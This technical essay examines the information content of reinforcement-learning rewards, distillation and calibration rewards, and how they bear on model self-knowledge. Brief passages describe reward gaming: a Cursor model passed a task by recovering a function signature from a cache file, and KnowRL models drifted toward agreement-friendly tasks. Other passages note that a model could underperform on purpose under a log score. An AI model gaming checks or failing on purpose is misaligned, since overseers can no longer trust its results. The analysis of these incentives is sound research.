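The method may also get slightly more than one bit from an attempt. It estimates each change in $J$ with two passes through the network, presumably by reading off the probability of the reference answer. If so, a failed attempt still shows how probable the right answer was, which a fail grade alone would not. But the reference answers still contain little information. One of the models trained on 919 AIME problems, whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the answer key contains at most about 9,200 bits.

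Rewarding the change in the probability of success is safer than rewarding the probability itself. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding the change, which is the advantage of a single step, leaves the best policy unchanged. The changes add up to the final reward minus the starting pass rate, which no choice of steps can affect. They also prove that rewarding the probability can favour the wrong policy. For example, an attempt with ten steps at a probability of 0.9 would earn 9 points, while one with two such steps would earn 1.8, even if both reached the same right answer.

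Developers can also measure the probability directly by having the model continue many times from the same point. Doing this 100 times for each of 20 steps takes 2,000 continuations. Each continuation ends in a single pass or fail, so each extra bit of information still requires at least one attempt.

### Comparing every token with a teacher

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an attempt, and a second model (the teacher) computes how probable each token would have been had the teacher been writing. Each token then gets its own advantage:

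$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows how this locates an error. Asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, a small Qwen model treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The penalties fell mainly on the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because, given that reasoning, the teacher model also assigned it a high probability.

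The company also measured how much faster a student learns this way. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems for 70 updates with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a rank-128 adapter. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The student matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten updates, and the company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computing. Part of that reduction came from shorter attempts and smaller batches, which work better with distillation than with outcome rewards.

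But the student was learning something the teacher had already found. Everything the teacher learned about the answer key during its 70 updates came from passes and fails, at one bit or less per attempt, and the student could get no more than that from the teacher. The experiment therefore measures how fast a model can copy the results of reinforcement learning, and the savings exclude the run that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab similarly describes reinforcement learning as a search for strategies and distillation as a shortcut to the strategy the search found.

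A stronger teacher can bring in new information. The company quotes figures from the Qwen team, whose starting model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the company's own experiments as independent confirmation that the method is efficient.

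In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the tokens that the student writes, so the scores cannot reveal a correct step that the student never tries. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when the teacher's signal helps and when it does harm.

### Written feedback

A reviewer can also explain in words what went wrong, for example "the sign in line 3 is wrong because you squared only one side". The policy gradient needs numbers, so developers have to convert the comment into a numerical reward. If they reduce it to a score from 0 to 10, the score carries at most 3.5 bits.

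Self-distillation can keep more of the comment's information. The developers put the comment into the model's context and have the same model recompute the probability of every token in its earlier attempt, which should make the tokens in line 3 less probable. The model with the comment then serves as the teacher for the model without it. This gives a score for each of 10,000 tokens, but the scores are computed only from the weights, the attempt and the comment, so they contain no more outside information than the comment did. Armandpour and colleagues list the choice of context for self-distillation as an open question.

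Thinking Machines Lab tested a related kind of self-distillation that used an earlier version of the model as the teacher instead of a comment. It had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised it to 83%. Fine-tuning had also raised the score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, and this rose to 41% after distillation. So a model can learn from another version of itself, although this doesn't show how well comments would work.

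### When outcomes are as good as step scores

A learner may not need step scores, even when they contain more bits. Jia and colleagues studied learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. They show that, under certain conditions, this takes at most polynomially more attempts than learning from step scores. The factor may grow as a power of the number of steps, but not exponentially.

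The proof relies on attempts that pass through the same state. Suppose that hikers walk from A to C by way of B, with two trails to choose from on each half, and record only their total times. Two hikers who took different trails to B and the same trail afterwards reveal the difference between the first two trails. With enough such overlaps, the totals are sufficient to predict the time for any route. Formally, if $\hat r$ is a step-by-step reward fitted to the totals, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

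$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The left side is the error in the predicted average reward of a new policy $\pi$. On the right, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward rules under consideration. The coverage $C$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. For each state and each step that can be taken in it, we divide the new policy's probability of reaching the state and taking the step by the old policy's probability of doing so. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

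The favourable part of this result doesn't help with language models. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so two attempts that have once differed can never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note, in their analysis of preference optimisation, that coverage then essentially has to hold for entire attempts. If a new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1.1 times as high as the old one did, the ratio for the whole attempt is $1.1^{1000}$, or about $10^{41}$. With a ratio that large, the theorem's upper limit on the error is too loose to be of practical use, but this doesn't show that learning from outcomes must fail, since the actual error may be much lower.

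A learner that collects its own attempts can do nearly as well with outcomes as with step scores if coverage is good. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it needs at most about $H$ times as many attempts. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the gap is exponential. If the reward rule has $d$ unknown quantities, a learner with step scores can find a good policy in a number of attempts that grows like $d^2$. With outcomes alone, the number grows at least as fast as $e^{cd}$ for some constant $c$. They show that this problem is as hard as a known guessing game in which nearly all guesses earn the same reward, so a bad guess gives almost no hint about what to try next.

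The guessing game resembles a task on which the model almost never succeeds. Step scores help most on such tasks, and least on tasks where pretraining has already brought the pass rate to a reasonable level.

### What the extra bits describe

Most of the information that step scores add is about the problem rather than the model. For example, whether it was valid to square both sides of an equation doesn't depend on which model did it. Step scores also show where the model goes wrong in more detail than a pass or fail does, but updating on either kind of reward doesn't train the model to state where it tends to fail.

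A teacher's probabilities describe the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by repeating its distillation experiment with a student that made 5,120 attempts at a single problem. The student's AIME score still came close to the teacher's. Knowing the answer to one problem would hardly help with any other, so the student must have learned the teacher's general way of working.

Copying a teacher can make self-knowledge worse. Suppose a teacher solves 90% of one type of problem and reports that rate when asked. A student that copies it but solves only 60% will learn to report 90% too. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students trained on a teacher's text acquired its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

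A written comment could describe the model itself, for example "you often lose signs when you square". But somebody would first have to find this out and then train the model to state it.

### Rewards for what a model says about itself

The most direct way to teach a self-model is to reward the model's statements about itself. Kale and Dhami did this in KnowRL, where the reward is the share of eight judgments that agree on whether the model can do a task. The reward doesn't depend on whether the judgments are correct, so a model that always answers "feasible" would earn the full reward.

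Kale and Dhami saw a related problem during training. Certain words and phrases made agreement more likely, and the models began to write tasks that were too simple or too complicated. To prevent this, Kale and Dhami filtered out tasks that were near-copies of earlier ones, contained giveaway keywords or read unnaturally. In one of their tests, the model proposes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible and then judges them again. Accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen, with about four fifths of each gain in the first 15 of 30 rounds. This test, like the reward, measures consistency, so the models may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

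A reward for calibrated confidence does check the statement against the facts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer together with its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1, and receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score. If the model is right with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

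The second term disappears when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so that is the best confidence to state. For example, a model that solves 60% of a certain type of problem gets the most reward by stating 60%. The first term grows with $p$, so the model still gets more reward by being right more often.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
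| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The student that copied its teacher's 90% would lose 0.09 per problem on average, and training would push its claims down towards 60%.

Like the squared error, a logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model could avoid them by giving wrong answers on purpose. With natural logarithms, a model that is right half of the time and states 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would get 0 by writing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under the squared error, honest effort would average 0.25, compared with 0 for deliberate failure.

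This reward doesn't lift the one-bit limit. The model writes the stated confidence itself, so the pass or fail is still the only information from outside. But training can now use results that it would otherwise discard. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem fail, and the model stated 80% confidence in half of them and 20% in the other half. The rewards are −0.64 and −0.04, which gives advantages of −0.30 and +0.30. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, every advantage would be zero.

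One bit per attempt is also enough for this purpose, because reinforcement learning runs already include enough attempts to measure a model's reliability on many types of task. The reward also adjusts as the model changes, since a confidence that was accurate last week earns less reward once the pass rate changes. The ALFWorld agents that learned to predict their own failures show that such training can work. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final prediction.

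The same approach could teach a model to grade its own proofs. A proof has no final answer for a program to match, so a grader has to give it a mark $g$, say 0, ½ or 1. The model states the mark $s$ that it expects, and its reward could be

$$R=\tfrac34\,g+\tfrac14\big(1-|s-g|\big).$$

A sound proof that the model marks as sound earns 1. A worthless proof earns ¼ if the model admits it is worthless and 0 if it claims the proof is sound. The reward has to score both the proof and the self-assessment. If it scored only the self-assessment, the model could get full marks by writing nonsense and admitting it. Three possible marks carry at most 1.6 bits, so this reward is hardly denser than a pass or fail.

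However, accurate marks wouldn't prove that the model has learned about itself. The model can read the proof as it grades, so a model that had only become better at checking proofs would do equally well. To test for this, researchers can have the model also grade another model's proofs of similar quality. If it grades its own no more accurately, it has learned to check proofs. Accurate confidence in its answers wouldn't prove self-knowledge either, because a model can predict many of its failures just from knowing which problems are hard for everyone.

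## Whether the scale of training makes up for few bits

One bit per episode is a low rate, but a large training run contains a great many episodes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, which makes

$$10{,}400\times32\times16=5{,}324{,}800$$

episodes. Other developers have since spent much more computing on reinforcement learning. If their runs contain billions of episodes, a self-model that R1-Zero could not have afforded may now be within reach.

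### From computing to episodes

Developers measure computing in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Training on one token takes about 6 operations for each weight the model uses, so an episode of $L$ tokens costs about $6PL$, where $P$ is the number of active weights (37 billion for R1-Zero). A budget of $C$ operations therefore buys about

$$N=\frac{C}{6PL}$$

episodes. Take a budget of $10^{25}$ operations, roughly what the pretraining of a large model cost in 2024, and a model with $10^{11}$ active weights. With episodes of 10,000 tokens, the budget buys about 1.7 billion of them. With episodes of a million tokens, it buys only 17 million. Size matters in the same way as length, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) makes the point that a fixed budget buys a larger model fewer attempts and fewer updates.

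The formula leaves out some of the computation. The model has to write each attempt before it can train on it, and some procedures also run the attempt through a reference version of the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) puts each of these steps at 2 more operations per weight per token. The 6 in the formula then becomes 8, or 10 with the reference version, and the number of episodes falls by 25% or 40%. The formula also omits attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so leaving it out affects the million-token figure most. Graders, tools and discarded attempts also use computation.

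R1-Zero provides a rough check on the formula. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At full speed, each chip does about $10^{15}$ operations per second, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that reinforcement learning achieves only 5–20% of that because generating text leaves much of the chips' capacity unused. That gives between $1.8\times10^{22}$ and $7.3\times10^{22}$ operations. If the attempts averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the formula predicts between 8 million and 66 million episodes. The true number was 5.3 million, so the formula's estimate was 1.5 to 12 times too high. The 1.7 billion is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

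### What is known about recent runs

The table collects figures for reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026. A dash marks a figure missing from the accounts below.

| Model | Computing for reinforcement learning | Relative to pretraining | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft, 2025) | about $4\times10^{19}$ operations | under 0.01% | about 46,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 101,000 GPU-hours | about 4% | 5.3 million |
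| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia, 2025) | 140,000 GPU-hours | under 1% | – |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | ten times that of o1 | – | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | – | about 100% | – |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor, 2026) | 20 times that of Composer 1 | over 100%, for all post-training | – |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and o3 come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. R1-Zero's share follows from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which puts the pretraining of its base model at 2.664 million GPU-hours. The Grok 4 figure is the weakest because it rests on Ord's reading of a chart from xAI's launch video in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Cursor, which makes a code editor, gives its own figures only as ratios in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026).

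Outside estimates can be far off. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Epoch AI quotes an estimate of $6\times10^{23}$ operations and 2 trillion generated tokens. R1-Zero's episodes, at 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each, total 27 to 53 billion tokens. R1 went through further stages of training, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of 40 to 75 times.

The share of training compute going to reinforcement learning has clearly risen. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but not quite there. There is some reason to expect the share to rise further. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total compute budget. The largest training runs exceeded $10^{26}$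 operations in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A developer who used $10^{26}$ operations for reinforcement learning alone would get ten times as many episodes as in the worked cases.

Calculating $N$ for a leading model requires its computing budget, active weights and tokens per episode, and the leading companies usually don't disclose any of these. OpenAI left the absolute numbers off the axes of its o1 charts, and Oxford AIGI notes that the major laboratories don't usually publish the length of their episodes. However, Cursor writes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens per episode, the budget of $10^{25}$ operations is enough for about 83 million episodes.

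Two essays from Dwarkesh Patel's site suggest larger numbers. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes labs as training on millions of checkable tasks, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. Multiplying these figures gives at least hundreds of millions of episodes. Neither essay gives a source for its figure, so the total rests on a commentator's impressions rather than a count.

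### Which self-models become affordable

The next table compares the number of episodes with what the earlier self-models require. It is based on 16 attempts per problem, so a list of 10 million outcomes takes 160 million episodes.

| Self-model | Episodes needed | R1-Zero (5.3 million) | Short episodes (1.7 billion) | Million-token episodes (17 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on 1,000 types of task | 100,000 | 53 times over | 17,000 times over | 170 times over |
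| List of 10 million outcomes | 160 million | 3% | 10 times over | 10% |
| Copy of 8 billion weights | at least 128 billion | 0.004% | 1.3% | 0.013% |

General facts, such as who developed the model, are missing from the table because outcome rewards don't supply them at any scale.

R1-Zero's training was already large enough for the reliability table. A larger run of 1.7 billion episodes would make the table more detailed, with enough episodes for 100 attempts at each of 17 million types of task. The list of outcomes is the only entry that the larger scale makes newly feasible, and only if episodes stay short.

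No plausible run pays for a full copy. At 16 bits per weight, a copy of the active weights takes $16P$ bits, so even at a full bit per episode the budget has to satisfy

$$\frac{C}{6PL}\ge16P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C\ge96\,P^2L.$$

A model with $10^{11}$ weights and 10,000 tokens per episode would need about $10^{28}$ operations to receive enough bits for a copy of itself, a thousand times the budget in the example. Doubling the model's size quadruples the number of operations needed, so larger models fall further short.

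### What reduces the count

These totals treat every episode as worth a full bit. Four things lower them.

The first is repetition. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, which works out at about 208,000 different questions for 5.3 million attempts. Given the starting weights, the prompts and the sampling noise, the answer key determines every reward, so

$$H(R_1,\dots,R_n\mid W_0,X,Z)\le H(F).$$

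The rewards can't contain more information than the answer key, however many times the model tries the problems. If a run of 1.7 billion episodes used a million problems and each answer contained 10 bits, the rewards could provide at most 10 million bits, or less than 0.01 bits per episode.

In measurements, extra attempts help less than new tasks or environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted separate exponents for the number of environments, tasks and attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B they were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09, and the order was the same in all 21 settings. If the exponents have their usual meaning, with error falling as a power of the amount of data, ten times as many environments would cut the error by 56% and ten times as many attempts would cut it by 19%.

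Repetition is less wasteful for a self-model, though, because measuring a success rate takes many attempts at the same kind of task. Once the key is known, further results add no bits, but they reduce the computation the learner needs.

Tasks that are too easy or too hard produce no update, so developers remove them. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which describes a large collection of software tasks, reports having the starting model attempt the tasks first and dropping those that were too easy or too hard. Those attempts use computing power but don't update the model. Tasks can also become too easy during training. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones.

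Filtering may be worse for self-knowledge than for skill. If developers keep the pass rate near one half throughout the run, a model rewarded for stating its confidence could do fairly well by always saying 50%. It would see few tasks that it nearly always or nearly never solves, so it would get little practice at recognising them.

Checker errors also reduce the information in each reward. If the checker mislabels a fraction $\varepsilon$ of both correct and incorrect attempts, a reward at a pass rate of one half carries $1-H(\varepsilon)$ bits, which is 0.71 bits with 5% errors and 0.53 with 10%. Some errors are not random. In one Cursor task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. A pass like that is weak evidence that the model can write the feature unaided, and a self-model built on such passes would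 be overconfident.

The last discount is for the bits that go into doing the task better, and nobody knows how large it is. Suppose that each group of 16 attempts carries 4.1 bits, the limit for problems with a single right answer, that half of the groups produce no update, and that 5% of marks are wrong. That leaves about 0.09 bits per episode, or 150 million bits for the run with short episodes, 1.5 million for the one with million-token episodes, and about 490,000 for R1-Zero. If 99% of those bits went into doing the task better, the remaining 1% would still be enough for the 3,000 bits of the reliability table in all three cases.

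Training therefore supplies enough bits for a modest self-model, and already did in January 2025. The obstacle is still that the update doesn't train the model to state its success rates, and more episodes don't change that.

### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

A separate argument against scale as a remedy is that reinforcement learning gives weak returns. Ord compared it with inference scaling, or letting a finished model write more tokens before it answers. OpenAI's charts for o1 plot accuracy on AIME problems against the logarithm of compute. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

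Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not said how much training GPT-5 received.

Ord assumed, based on earlier studies, that 100 times as much pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. By his estimates, matching that improvement with reinforcement learning would take about 1,000,000 times as much of it. The gains from reinforcement learning so far were cheap because spending on it started from almost nothing. Once that spending equals spending on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

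Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord had little data. He read his slopes off a few points on charts that lacked absolute numbers, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of total costs.

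The missing numbers matter less than this suggests, because calculating a slope requires only the ratios between budgets, and one version of the o1 chart labels those. But the training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test, so they give little support for a general factor of 10,000.

Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits pass rates with an S-curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, so the slope depends on where it is measured. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line both fit its runs well.

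Ord remarks that the poor scaling fits with the low information content of the rewards. The connection is looser than it looks. Suppose that a score rises with the logarithm of pretraining as $S=a+b\log_{10}C$, and that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computing for the same effect. Then

$$S=a+b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10^4}=(a-4b)+b\log_{10}C.$$

The whole line moves down by $4b$, but the slope is still $b$. A constant inefficiency, however large, increases the training needed for early and later gains by the same factor. The slope flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

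Longer episodes could explain part of why scores rise more slowly with compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The length of R1-Zero's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If length is proportional to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the episodes. A score that rises with the logarithm of the episode count would then have half the slope, plotted against the logarithm of compute, that it would have if episode length stayed fixed. Ord's figures imply a slope one third that of pretraining, so growing episodes could explain much of the difference, though not all of it. Repeated problems and pass rates that drift towards 100% would also lower the slope.

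These curves measure accuracy on mathematics and similar tests, not self-knowledge, and a model could improve greatly on those tests without getting any better at predicting its own failures. The dispute still matters for predicting how many episodes future runs will contain. If returns are as poor as Ord thinks, developers may stop increasing their budgets. Epoch AI agrees with him that the gains come largely through longer outputs, which also use up the budget. If episodes become ten times as long whenever the budget grows tenfold, the number of episodes stays the same.

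Slow returns would help a self-model in one way, because the abilities it describes would change more slowly. On Ord's slope, accuracy rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase in training, or about 4.5 points for a doubling. The second half of a run of 17 million episodes contains more than 8 million episodes, 80 times as many as the reliability table needs. Over that half, the average success rate changes by less than the five-point error of the measurements.

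## Whether the self-knowledge is already there after pretraining

The bound on reward information leaves out anything the starting weights already contain, which allows another reply to the objection. If pretraining has already given the model a self-model, the rewards don't have to build one, only elicit it by making the model use it more often. Selecting an existing behaviour takes very few bits, and experiments in mathematics show that tiny updates can have large effects. But there is much less evidence that pretraining leaves a self-model to select.

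### The cost of selection

Suppose that a pretrained model checks its work for sign errors in one attempt out of 1,000, and that training should make it do so every time. Let $q$ be the share of attempts with the check, $\pi$ the model's original distribution over attempts, and $\pi_B$ the same distribution restricted to attempts with the check. Each of those attempts is $1/q$ times as likely under $\pi_B$ as under $\pi$, so the information needed to get from one to the other is

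$$D(\pi_B\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_B}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi_B(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]=\log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

A behaviour that appears in one attempt in 1,000 requires about 10 bits, and one that appears in one attempt in a million requires about 20. The number of bits depends on how rare the behaviour is, not how complicated it is.

Rewards can make the check more common if it raises the pass rate. If attempts with the check pass 50% of the time and all others pass 25% of the time, the odds of finding the check are twice as high among passing attempts as among all attempts. If the developers repeatedly train the model to reproduce its passing attempts, these odds double each round. Starting at 1 to 999, they reach 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds, so the model then checks its work about half of the time. If the check makes the pass rate only 1.1 times as high, the same change takes 73 rounds.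 The policy gradient also makes the check more common, though at a different speed.

Ten bits of selection still take far more than ten episodes. In one of R1-Zero's batches of 8,192 attempts, a one-in-1,000 behaviour would appear about eight times. Four of those attempts would pass, compared with two without the check, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Selection also requires the behaviour to exist already. Random guessing would produce a given 3,000-bit table of success rates about once in $2^{3000}$ attempts, which in practice is never. Selection could bring out such a table only if pretraining had put most of it into the weights.

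### Why a general habit may cost more

The figure of 10 bits applies if one change turns the behaviour on everywhere. If the model needs a separate change for each of 1,000 types of task, the total rises to 10,000 bits. That is still only 0.2% of R1-Zero's ceiling of 5.3 million bits, or 0.7% of the tighter figure of 1.4 million.

The number of attempts is a bigger problem. With 5,300 attempts per type, a one-in-1,000 behaviour appears about five times in each type. Two or three of those five attempts would pass, compared with one or two out of five without the behaviour. That difference is hardly enough to start the doubling. So training can select a general self-model quickly if the pretrained model has a common mechanism behind it, but only slowly if each situation has its own mechanism.

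### Thirteen trained weights

The adapter experiments of Thinking Machines went no lower than about 3 million trained weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went down to a single one. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many weight matrices can share them. Thirteen of these numbers at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

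The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a reward for the right final answer. The model reached 91% with 13 trained weights and 95% with 120. With the same numbers of weights, supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84%.

The size of this improvement is unclear because the paper gives two starting scores. The text gives 76%, but a results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion weights. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 13 weights added 15 points if the starting score was 76%, but about 3 if it was 88.2%, in which case the supervised training made the model worse.

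Harder tests give a better idea of the effect. In a separate set of runs, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests. The average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained weights and to 53.2% with 196, while training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%. So 13 weights produced about two thirds of the full improvement, and 196 produced 87% of it. (The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another team's work, so the comparison relies on matching test conditions.)

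The model also needed to keep very little of the reward information in the GSM8K run. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each make 90,000 episodes. Since each problem has one right answer, a group of four attempts carries at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, so the limit for the whole run is about 52,000 bits. The 13 weights could hold at most 208 bits, or 0.4% of that limit. The researchers' choice among seven learning rates adds at most about 3 bits.

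Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Qwen may also have seen similar problems during pretraining. Meta's Llama models responded less. With 500 trained weights, Llama reached 85% on GSM8K, but with fewer than five it barely improved. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many weights to perform as well.

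Earlier exposure to the problems would fit the selection argument quite well, since it is one way the knowledge could already be there. But it makes the result a poor guide to self-knowledge, because pretraining text contains many mathematics problems but few descriptions of the particular model being trained. The main experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show what pretraining alone had supplied.

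### Why a few bits can do so much

Morris and colleagues also explain why supervised training needs more weights. An example answer contains both the steps that matter and incidental details such as wording, without marking which is which, so the model has to store some of both. In reinforcement learning, the effects of incidental details cancel over many attempts, as misplaced credit does. If a feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the reward, that correlation is two standard errors above zero after about 400 attempts.

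The reward's few bits can therefore have a large effect when the pretrained model needs only a small change, but they all concern the rewarded task. A reward for correct mathematics can select a habit of checking for sign errors but not a more accurate answer to "how often do you make sign errors?", because only the habit affects the score.

### How short a program can adapt a model

The number of trained weights is only one way to measure how close a pretrained model is to a skill. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a more general one, the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance. The hypothesis in the title holds that models learn nearly all of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. For a task $T$, a target score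 $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model's weights at no cost.

No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so the team looked for short programs in three ways. Some programs contain a prompt with a few examples, some contain training data and fine-tune the model on it before using the model, and others contain the weights of an adapter. The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. A program's length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries.

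Very short programs greatly improved the models' scores. The three pretrained models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-weight version, a program of 3,992 bits raised the English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

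The last part of the improvement required much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo model, which has 7 billion weights, needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. That is close to the maximum amount of information that all of R1-Zero's rewards could carry. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, needed about 50 billion bits. These are the shortest programs the team found, so the true minimum may be far lower.

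Pretraining made a good score possible, and post-training made it much easier to reach. The best GSM8K score for the 7-billion-weight Olmo model was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. But reaching that performance often took a program of millions of bits after pretraining alone, compared with thousands after post-training. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. Part of post-training's effect may come from its data, which included the GSM8K training problems.

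Whether a skill is "already there" is therefore a matter of degree. A skill that takes 10 bits to bring out and one that takes 5 million are both in the pretrained model in some sense, but rewards can easily select only the first. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure a self-knowledge task. A one-line prompt can supply general facts, such as a model's name and developer, but a prompt can supply its success rates only if somebody has measured them.

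### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues gave early evidence of this kind of self-assessment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) cites that paper for two ways of measuring confidence, from token probabilities and from what the model states in words. It also cites the 2022 paper for the point that calibration often gets worse after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

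*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence over the meanings of answers, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion weights or fewer.

The pretraining loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that in text like the current prompt, a certain answer follows in a share $p$ of cases, and the model gives it probability $q$. Its average loss is

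$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. A model that has learned to predict well will therefore spread its probability in proportion to how often each answer turns out to be right.

This kind of calibration requires very little self-knowledge. The model only has to predict text, and when the answer is uncertain, a good prediction spreads probability over several answers. An observer can estimate the model's confidence by sampling many answers and counting them, but the model may be unable to state it. Still, the information is in the model's output probabilities, and training would only have to teach the model to state it. That makes the model a much better starting point for the confidence reward described earlier than one with no information about its chances of being right.

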